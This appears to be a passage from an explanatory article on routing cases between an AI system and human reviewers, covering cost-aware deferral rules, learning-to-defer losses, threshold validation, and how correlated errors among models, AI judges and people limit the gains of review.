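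Some of that gain came from extra human effort on each remaining photograph. Raghu and colleagues held the total number of doctors' readings fixed, so when the algorithm took the easy photographs, several doctors could read each of the others. Their router ranked photographs by human error minus AI error and calculated human error for the number of readings each photograph would get.

### When some errors do more harm than others

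Letting a false sentence through is usually worse than flagging a true one. Suppose publishing a false sentence costs the company $200, a needless flag costs $20, and a review still costs $6. Reviewers are right 85% of the time, whether the sentence is true or false. The company can now publish a sentence, flag it automatically or send it to a reviewer, and the best choice depends on how likely the sentence is to be false. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in dollars.

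| Chance that the sentence is false | Publish | Flag | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | **6.00** | 19.40 | 9.81 |
| 15% | 30.00 | 17.00 | **13.05** |
| 50% | 100.00 | **10.00** | 22.50 |

Review has the lowest expected loss when the chance that a sentence should be flagged is between about 5% and 23%. A sentence at 50%, where the AI system is least sure, shouldn't go to a reviewer, because the reviewer might wrongly clear it and a needless flag does little harm. A router that sent the most uncertain sentences to people would therefore pick the wrong ones.

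Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, give the general rule. Write $p$ for the chance that the sentence is false, $e$ for the chance that the AI system's verdict is wrong and $c_{\text{err}}$ for the cost of that particular mistake. The router should send the case to a reviewer with accuracy $a$ when

$$e\,c_{\text{err}}>c+(1-a)\big[p\,c_{\text{miss}}+(1-p)\,c_{\text{false alarm}}\big].$$

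The left side is the expected cost of trusting the AI system, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes.

They tested the rule on a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. They treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do one review, and a false alarm as 3 times as bad. If the reviewer is always right, the router should then send a "safe" verdict for review if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a "warm" verdict only if that chance is above 33%.

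A model that combined six signals ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.889 compared with 0.869. But the confidence rule resulted in a lower daily burden, equivalent to 0.416 reviews compared with 0.567 for the six-signal model. The six-signal model had to separate risks just above 1% from those just below it, and 1,195 training examples were probably too few for that.

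Both figures assume a reviewer who never errs. Yu and colleagues reduced the cost to 0.596 without any reviewer by adjusting the classifier's verdicts to reflect the cost of each type of error. A company whose two types of error cause very unequal harm should therefore adjust the AI system's verdicts first, then check how much reviewers improve the results.

Unequal harms also change how review affects accuracy. The classifier was right on about 93% of the days the six-signal router sent for review, roughly the same as its overall accuracy, because the router targeted rare but harmful misses. A reviewer who was right on 90% of those days would therefore have lowered overall accuracy. A company that wants to reduce harm should judge its router by the harm from the remaining errors as well as by their number.

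### Filling a fixed number of review slots

The company's ten reviewers can check only 1,500 of its 10,000 daily sentences, even if more are worth reviewing. The router should rank the sentences by expected saving, $L(h-q)-c$, and send the top 1,500, or fewer if the saving reaches zero first. Yu and colleagues prove that this method saves the most for a fixed number of review slots, and that each added slot saves no more than the one before.

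If all the company's sentences followed the 90% example, 2,000 of them would be hard. The 1,500 reviews would raise accuracy from 90% to 94.05% and leave 500 hard sentences with the AI system. Another review would save 200 × 0.27 − 6 = 48 dollars, so the company should hire more reviewers.

Ranking cases by expected saving can give a very different order from ranking them by the AI system's chance of error. If the AI system has a 55% chance of being right about one sentence and a reviewer has a 57% chance, review improves the odds of a correct answer by only 2 percentage points. If the chances for another sentence are 75% and 95%, review improves them by 20 points, even though the AI system is less likely to be wrong about that sentence.

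*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which answers to review. The test used 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. One queue ranked answers by their estimated chance of being wrong. The other multiplied that chance by how easy the error was to correct and how serious it was. The queues caught about the same number of wrong answers, roughly 142 and 144, but about 102 of those in the second queue could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 in the first.

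No people took part in the test, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as correctable. The queue with more correctable errors also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of those were hard to fix. These figures understate the simpler queue's value to a reviewer who can withhold a doubtful answer without correcting it.

The company also has to choose between checking many sentences once and checking fewer sentences several times. In the Google DeepMind study, majority votes on the low-confidence sentences were only 2 percentage points more accurate than single ratings. At the accuracies measured there, 1,500 single checks would produce about 132 more correct verdicts a day than the AI fact-checker alone. If a majority vote takes three checks, the same effort would cover 500 sentences and produce about 54 more than the AI alone. Single checks are better here, though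 majority votes could be better for errors that do much more harm.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule needs an estimate of $q$ and $h$ for every case. In learning to defer, a model learns to make the comparison from examples, each with a case $x$, the right answer $y$ and a human expert's answer $m$. The model learns a classifier, which gives the answer $\hat y(x)$, and a router $r(x)$, which is 1 if the expert should take the case and 0 if not. The joint loss is

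$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x)\neq y]+r(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases. This is the error rate of the classifier and the expert as a team. It is lowest when the router defers if

$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\geq\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x),$$

that is, if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the chance that the model's best answer is right. This is the cost rule with free reviews.

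A computer can't easily minimise this loss in small steps. A tiny change to the model usually changes none of its answers, so the number of errors stays the same and gives no hint about which change would help. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives each answer a score, then converts the scores into shares $s$ that add up to 1. The surrogate loss for one example is

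$$-\log s_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards the model for putting a large share on the right answer. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and rewards the model for putting a large share on "defer". The model then chooses the option with the largest share.

If a sentence has a 60% chance of being inaccurate and a 40% chance of being accurate, and the reviewer has an 85% chance of being right, the average loss is lowest when the shares are 0.32 for "inaccurate", 0.22 for "accurate" and 0.46 for "defer". These are the three probabilities divided by their sum, 1.85. "Defer" has the largest share, as the optimal rule requires. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss always produces the optimal rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

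A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, train another model to predict whether the expert is right, and compare the two predictions. Mozannar and Sontag object that this classifier can't adapt to the expert, for example by concentrating on the cases the expert gets wrong. They compared joint training with the simpler method on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using a simulated expert who was perfect on half of the categories and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and the simpler method reached 62.33%. With the full training set, joint training's advantage averaged only about one percentage point across experts of varying skill.

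Mozannar and Sontag also simulated an average human annotator from real people's labels. Joint training reached 96.29% accuracy and the simpler method 95.09%, but joint training sent 48% of the images to the annotator, compared with 21% for the simpler method. That is about 23 additional reviews for each additional right answer, or 139 dollars at 6 dollars per review. The extra reviews would be worth paying for if an error costs 200 dollars, but not if it costs 100. Mozannar and Sontag's method can account for the cost of a review, and a company that uses it should include that cost.

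Joint training is possible only if the company can train the classifier. If it buys access to a language model, it can usually train only the router. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue against joint training even where it is possible, because the classifier would be weakest on the cases that usually go to people and would have to take over those cases whenever reviewers were away.

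### Several reviewers and what the training data must contain

With several reviewers, the optimal rule is to send the case to the one most likely to be right about it, if that person is more likely to be right than the AI system. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that early surrogate losses covered a single expert and that researchers first extended them to several in 2023.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that adding a separate "defer" option for each reviewer distorts training. The shares given to all the options, answers and reviewers alike, must add up to 1. With ten reviewers who are each right with probability 85%, the model divides every probability by 9.5, so an answer with a probability of 60% gets a share of about 6%. The order of the options stays correct, but a training example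 counts for more when more reviewers get it right, which can make the classifier worse. One earlier fix rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right. This lowers the other reviewers' scores, so a specialist in a rare kind of case may never be assigned any cases.

Montreuil and colleagues instead separately estimate each reviewer's chance of being right, then compare it with the AI system's. This method did better than the version with shared options in all 36 matched comparisons on photographs of clothing. It resembles the worker-task matrix, which also has a separate estimate for each worker. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, go further and let the estimate change with the reviewer's recent results.

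Learning to defer usually takes much more data than the matrix, because the established methods need every expert's answer to every training case. With 5,000 training cases, the company's ten reviewers would have to make 50,000 judgements, ten times as many as for a matrix with five task types. This would take the whole team more than 33 working days.

Alves and colleagues' method needs only one reviewer's answer per case. They train a single model to predict, from the features of the case and the identity of the reviewer, whether that reviewer will be right. If there is little data on one reviewer, the model can rely on patterns that the whole team shares, much as matrix factorisation does. A separate program then assigns a batch of cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. In fraud detection tests with nine simulated analysts, the method lowered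 the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It hasn't shown the same gain with real analysts.

The company could combine the two approaches by giving such a model each reviewer's row of the matrix instead of the reviewer's name. A new reviewer would then need to review a few gold cases, but the model wouldn't need retraining. These studies didn't test that combination, so it is only a plausible design.

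A simpler combination estimates the reviewer's accuracy from the matrix and the AI system's accuracy from its calibrated confidence on the case. Ben should then get the medical claims on which the AI system's predicted reliability is below 77%. In the earlier example of drug names and dosages, he gets the dosages. This needs no training data beyond the matrix and a set of cases for calibrating the AI system.

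### Choosing a threshold and confirming it on new cases

A company that starts with a single confidence threshold can use old cases to work out what each threshold would have achieved. If the AI system keeps a share $s$ of the cases and is right on a fraction $a$ of them, and reviewers are right on a fraction $b$ of the rest, overall accuracy is

$$R=s\,a+(1-s)\,b.$$

If the company tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the one that reaches the target with the fewest human reviews, it will tend to pick one that reached the target by chance. It should therefore choose the threshold on one set of cases, fix it, and check it on cases that weren't used to choose it.

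*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure called READY. The researchers, at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then gives its verdict and its confidence.

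The researchers chose each system's threshold on 375 audits and checked it on the other 375. The target was 76% accuracy for the agent and reviewers together. To allow for luck, they required the threshold to give 81% accuracy on the first half. A system qualified if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its combined accuracy in the second half was at least 76%. The table shows four of the systems.

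| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of confidence | Sent to review | Accuracy with review | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more human review to qualify. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguishes its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so it can safely decide more cases without human review.

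The GLM-5.2 result shows why the check on new cases matters. Its threshold reached at least 81% on the first half but only 76.2% on the second, too close to the target to rule out luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

The exact review percentages can be misleading because systems tend to use only a few confidence levels, so a small change in the target can move a large block of cases into or out of review. Gemini-3.1-Pro used just five levels and met the target only with full review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence had the better AUROC. But Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target.

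A bigger weakness is that the study included no human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would correctly resolve 90% of the cases sent to them, however hard those cases were. At the thresholds in the table, Sonnet 5 would qualify if reviewers were right on only 67.7% of cases, but GPT-5.4 would need them to be right on 80.5%. If the assumed figure falls to 80% and the thresholds change to match, Sonnet 5 has to send 41.6% of its cases to review and GPT-5.4 has to send 68.8%. The target is also modest. To reach 85%, every system would have to send more than 90% of its cases to people, even if reviewers were right on 90% of them.

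Chatrath and colleagues also tried a rule similar to routing by task type. It sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applied a confidence threshold to the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but on average it sent slightly fewer cases to review than confidence alone (48.9% compared with 53.0%). Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite ones, so the category helped predict whether a verdict was right. Confidence still helped separate right from wrong verdicts within each category, which supports using each category's past accuracy together with case-level confidence.

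## Checking whether the AI system and the reviewers fail on the same cases

Suppose an AI system is right on 80% of the cases in one task type and a reviewer is right on 75%. Those figures don't show whether routing will help. A router can beat the AI system only by finding cases that the AI system gets wrong and the reviewer gets right, and there may be many of these or none. The table shows two ways 100 cases could turn out.

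| Outcome | Errors are independent | Reviewer misses everything the AI system misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 75 |
| Only the AI system right | 20 | 5 |
| Only the reviewer right | 15 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |

If an AI system is correct on 80% of cases and a reviewer on 75%, and their errors are independent, a perfect router reaches 95% accuracy. If the reviewer misses every case the AI system misses, no router can do better than 80%. The worker-task matrix contains the same two accuracies in both situations, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

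### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

Shi and colleagues, in their study of safety-related judgements, name the two outcomes in which only one side is right. The opportunity, $\Omega$, is the share of cases on which the reviewer is right and the AI system is wrong. The risk, $R$, is the share on which the AI system is right and the reviewer is wrong. If $q$ and $h$ are the overall accuracies of the AI system and the reviewer, an oracle router, which always picks a right answer if either side has one, has accuracy

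$$O=q+\Omega=h+R.$$

The oracle beats the AI system by $\Omega$ and the reviewer by $R$, so its gain over the better single source is the smaller of these margins. In the example with independent errors, the margins are 15 and 20 points, so the gain is 15 points.

Shared errors reduce both numbers. Write $S$ for the share of cases that both get wrong, minus the share that chance alone would produce. Then

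$$\Omega=h(1-q)-S,\qquad R=q(1-h)-S,$$

so each extra point of shared error takes a point off the oracle's gain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, connect this excess to the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of errors:

$$S=\rho\sqrt{q(1-q)\,h(1-h)}.$$

They studied pairs of language models, but the formula holds for any two workers. The table applies it to the example. The last column assumes yes/no questions, on which two wrong answers always match.

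| Error correlation | Both wrong | Opportunity | Oracle accuracy | Accuracy when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 11.5% | 91.5% | 88.2% |
| 0.4 | 11.9% | 8.1% | 88.1% | 84.9% |
| 0.6 | 15.4% | 4.6% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| 0.87 (the maximum) | 20.0% | 0% | 80.0% | 78.9% |

The correlation can't reach 1 because the reviewer makes more errors than the AI system. At the highest possible correlation, an answer they agree on is slightly less likely to be right than an average answer from the AI system. People may not account for this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who treats agreement with an AI system as independent confirmation and so counts the same evidence twice.

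Medicine provides a real example. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, ran a commercial AI system on the mammograms of 454 women who had developed a second cancer in the other breast. They compared its results with the radiologists' original readings in a two-by-two table:

| | AI system found the cancer | AI system missed it |
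|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist found it** | 205 | 38 |
| **Radiologist missed it** | 66 | 145 |

The AI system found 59.7% of the cancers and the radiologists found 53.5%. They had 145 missed cancers in common, so an oracle router would have found only 38 more than the AI system alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 85, and the oracle router would have found 98 more. The correlation between their errors is about 0.54.

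This table covers only women who had cancer. The AI system also raised 28 false alarms among 454 women who did not, and the radiologists had read 25 of those 28 mammograms as negative. Routing some cases to the radiologists could therefore also have prevented false alarms.

### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

The router needs joint data even when the AI system and the reviewer each give a calibrated probability. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that simply following whichever is more confident is not safe, and neither is any other rule of this kind.

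The setting is a yes/no question and two or more agents, who may be people or AI systems. Each agent gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, and alone would answer yes whenever that probability is above 50%. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule that chooses one answer using only the agents' probabilities. The strategy is "reliable" if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent on every possible set of cases. This is a weak requirement, since the point of collaborating is to be more accurate than the best agent. The theorem is that every reliable strategy always follows the same agent, except possibly when another agent is completely certain.

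To prove this, Peng and colleagues take any other strategy and construct cases on which it does worse than every agent. Their construction gives the following 17 claims for the rule "follow whoever is more confident":

| Number of claims | Correct answer | AI system's probability of "true" | Reviewer's probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | true | 80% | 100% |
| 3 | false | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | true | 100% | 40% |

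The AI system and the reviewer are both calibrated. Of the 15 claims that the AI system considers 80% likely to be true, 12 are true, and of the five that the reviewer considers 40% likely to be true, two are true. The AI system alone gets 14 claims right, and the reviewer alone gets 15. On the three false claims in both groups, the rule follows the AI system, which is 80% confident in "true", over the reviewer, who is 60% confident in "false". The rule therefore gets those three wrong and gets 14 claims right in total.

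If we add 17 claims with the roles swapped, the AI system and the reviewer each get 29 of the 34 right, but the rule gets only 28. Averaging the two probabilities fails on the same claims. Peng and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. For each agent, they find a combination of probabilities at which the strategy overrules that agent, build a set of cases on which overruling the agent lowers accuracy, and then join the sets.

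The exception exists because a calibrated agent that gives 100% is right every time, whatever the others predict. One side can therefore make most of the decisions while the other overrides it only when certain that it is wrong. Even 95% confidence isn't enough, because it is an average over many cases and may be far too high on the cases where the other side disagrees. In the example, the AI system's 80% confidence was accurate over 15 claims, but the system was wrong on all three claims that the reviewer thought false.

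The solution is data on joint outcomes. In the 34 claims, whenever one side gives 80% and the other gives 40%, the claim is false. A router that had learned this from checked claims would get all 34 right. Learning to defer uses such data, but the worker-task matrix doesn't. If the fact-checking company sends Ben every medical claim on which the AI system's predicted reliability is below 77%, it relies on his 80% average over all medical claims, but he may be right much less often on the ones that are hard for the AI system.

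The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that following the more confident side usually fails. It also covers only yes/no questions and counts all errors as equally bad. If the goal is to minimise the squared error of a probability, averaging the agents' probabilities is reliable in Peng and colleagues' sense. They leave open what happens with more than two possible answers, or when something is known about the kinds of cases that will arrive. The theorem also doesn't cover strategies that use information from the case itself, as most practical routers do.

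### When one system repeats the same mistake

Joint data are useful only if there are enough of them, and similar cases provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases. Suppose the company checks 200 sentences, 20 about each of ten products. If the AI system misreads a product's specification, it may get most of the sentences about that product wrong.

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate. For $n$ cases in clusters of $m$, where the results within a cluster have correlation $\rho$, it is

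$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an average. For 200 cases in clusters of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each cluster, it is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 200 cases provide as much information as about 19 independent cases. If the measured accuracy is 80%, its standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with under 3 for 200 independent cases.

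A correlation of 0.5 may be unusually high. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested how well AI systems find errors planted in scientific papers. If finding one error in a paper made a system more likely to find the others, the number found would vary more from paper to paper than if each error were found independently. Averaged over ten systems, the variance was only 1.04 times what independence would produce, whereas in the product example it would be 10.5 times.

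The way the company runs a test can also create clusters of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) detected no such pattern in one model when drawing each answer independently, but did detect one when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a prompt with worked examples. Accuracy measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy with another, however many questions the test contains.

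Spreading the checks across more products remedies this. With the same correlation of 0.5, two sentences about each of 100 products would count as roughly 133 independent cases, and one sentence about each of 200 products would count as the full 200.

### When different models share mistakes

Human review is slow, so the company might prefer to get a second opinion from another AI system. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

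When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often, even when their companies and designs differed. This measure doesn't show how often both models are wrong. It matters for oversight because a company that looks for disagreements won't notice two identical wrong answers.

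Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Their starting point is a measure called error consistency,

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that their accuracies would produce by chance. For accuracies of 80% and 75%, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.65. Independent errors give $k=0$, and the fully shared errors in the first table give (0.95 − 0.65)/0.35 = 0.86. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also takes into account which wrong answer each model chose and the probability it gave to each option. Among 130 models, CAPA rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

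They also found that AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers, gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. Using a different model as the checker therefore only partly solves the problem of a model approving its own mistakes.

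The effective sample size formula also applies to panels of judges, with the number of judges as both $n$ and $m$. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used it for nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. *SynthAVE* (2026) used it for 21 judge configurations that checked product labels for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with recent frontier models at choosing the better of two responses.

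| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three frontier judges come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The correlation between frontier models' errors barely changed after Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the items were for the small models. Frontier models' errors were much less correlated with those of small models, at 0.07.

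More effective votes don't guarantee a more accurate verdict. A mixed panel of 11 frontier and small models had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. On harder safety judgements, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of the models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right roughly 98% of the time.

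Choosing models from different families may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models on false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairs from different families had an error correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The two models' error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation. A company may therefore gain nothing by replacing its second checker with one from a different family if the new one is less accurate.

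With three or more workers, their accuracies and the correlations between pairs don't determine the ceiling. Suppose that three workers each get two of four cases wrong, and that every pair is wrong together on exactly one case. If all three miss the same case and each misses one other case alone, the ceiling is 75%. If a different pair misses each of three cases and nobody misses the fourth, the ceiling is 100%.

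*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition maths questions, more than twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. This rests on only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Chen recommends counting the questions that every model gets wrong, since no router or vote that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those.

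Models look more complementary when the job is to find errors in a long document. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 71.6% for the best model to 83.3% for all the models combined. A person can check each reported error, so nobody has to choose between conflicting answers. But each added system can also report errors that aren't there, and Litvak didn't count those.

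### When people and models share mistakes

Two models' errors generally overlap more than a person's and a model's do, as Shi and colleagues found for safety-related judgements. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, using photographs of the kind used as evidence in civil disputes. The models' errors were strongly correlated with each other and largely uncorrelated with people's. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical between people.

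Kohli's results support the same conclusion, with ten people equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison probably favors people, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

A person and a model can still fail on the same case, for several reasons. One is that the case lacks the information needed to judge it. Some of the cancers in Jung and colleagues' study weren't visible on the mammogram, and doctors found them by ultrasound or MRI. Neither a radiologist nor an AI system could have found those from the mammogram alone, so routing can't help, but a different test can. In other cases, only the model may lack the information. Two of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law concerned a government resolution that the researchers hadn't included in the prompt. Every model failed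 one of these questions and all but one model failed the other, but a lawyer with the document could probably have answered both.

Differences in difficulty between cases are also enough to make errors overlap. Suppose the AI system and the reviewer are each right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, with independent errors within each group. If half the cases are hard, both are wrong on 8.1% of all cases, compared with 5.1% if their errors were independent across all cases.

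People and models may also rely on the same sources. A model can learn a popular misconception from the human writing it is trained on, and a reviewer who searches the web may find the same mistaken page as the AI fact-checker. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that image models trained on more data make mistakes more like people's, so the overlap in mistakes may grow.

Reviewers who see the AI system's answer may copy its mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read mammograms first and radiologists read them second. Of the 45 cancers the radiologists missed, the AI system had also missed 32. The radiologists could see which areas the AI system had marked, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the overlap came from its influence and how much from the difficulty of the images.

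A wrong answer key can make it look as if the AI system and the reviewers failed together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 models made similar errors when they estimated quantities, with a correlation of about 0.65 after limiting the effect of extreme items. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%. The key was therefore not the main cause of the shared errors, but the company can't know whether the same is true of its own gold cases without auditing them.

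Some differences between the cases that AI systems and people miss are large enough to be useful for routing. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI system or the human readers had found, but not both. The cancers that the AI system missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the human readers missed. If this pattern holds more widely, a second human reading might be most useful for small lesions.

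It seems hard to use prompts to make an AI system fail on different cases from humans. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested instructing models to correct likely human errors, argue against the human view or use different information. Human and AI forecasting errors stayed positively correlated in 11 of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

### Estimating the overlap from double-rated cases

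To measure opportunity and risk, the company needs cases that both the AI system and a reviewer have judged, and for which it knows the right answer. If it tested the AI system and the reviewers on the same gold cases, it already has them, provided it kept the results for each case as well as the percentages in the matrix. The cases should be a random sample of real work, and the reviewers shouldn't see the AI system's answers.

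Suppose the company double-rates 400 sentences, which takes its ten reviewers about an hour and a half. The AI system gets 80 wrong, and the reviewers get 32 of those right. The opportunity is 32/400 = 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 11%. With only 100 sentences, the interval would be about 3% to 13%. Clusters of similar sentences would widen both intervals.

A single table for all the sentences shows the ceiling, but it doesn't show how much of it a real router can reach. If a router sends a whole group of cases to people, accuracy on that group changes by $\Omega-R$. The company therefore needs a separate table for each group that its router can recognise, such as a task type or a range of AI confidence. Take these invented figures:

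| AI system's confidence | Share of cases | Opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 30% | 20% |
| High | 85% | 4% | 14% |

An oracle router would gain 0.15 × 30 + 0.85 × 4 = 7.9 percentage points over the AI system. A router that can distinguish only these two groups should send the low-confidence cases to the reviewers, for a gain of 0.15 × (30 − 20) = 1.5 points. To gain more, it would have to predict which low-confidence cases the reviewers will get right.

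Part of the oracle's gain may also be luck. A reviewer who answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin is right on half of the AI system's errors. If the AI system is right on 80% of cases, the opportunity is 10%, but no real router could use it, because nothing about a case predicts how the coin will land. People in Tan and colleagues' study did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators, so at least some of their correct answers on those images were probably guesses. The company can check for this by having several reviewers judge the same cases. If nearly all the reviewers are right on the cases the AI system gets wrong, the opportunity is real, but if they split evenly, much of it may be guesswork.

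Correct answers are often the most expensive part of the test to obtain, and Gorbett and colleagues show how to detect some shared errors without them. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have accepted the false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate at which the two models accept the same false claim. The true rate may be much higher, because the check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

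The double-rated cases can also show that a router isn't worth building. Chen proposes calculating the largest gain the data allow before training one. If reviewers corrected the AI system on only ten of the 400 sentences, the opportunity would be 2.5%. The company could be 95% confident that it was below about 4.2%, which means that even a perfect router would correct at most about 42 of every 1,000 sentences.

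## Testing a router against the AI system or the reviewers alone

A router is worth using only if it is more accurate than both the AI system alone and the reviewers alone. Testing this, like choosing a threshold, requires cases that played no part in building the router. The oracle router's accuracy is the highest that any router can reach.

Compared with the AI system alone, a router changes the number of right answers only on cases that it hands over and that exactly one side gets right. Suppose that, in a test on $n$ cases, reviewers correct $b$ of the AI system's errors and replace $c$ of its right answers with wrong ones. The gain in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

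$$G=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

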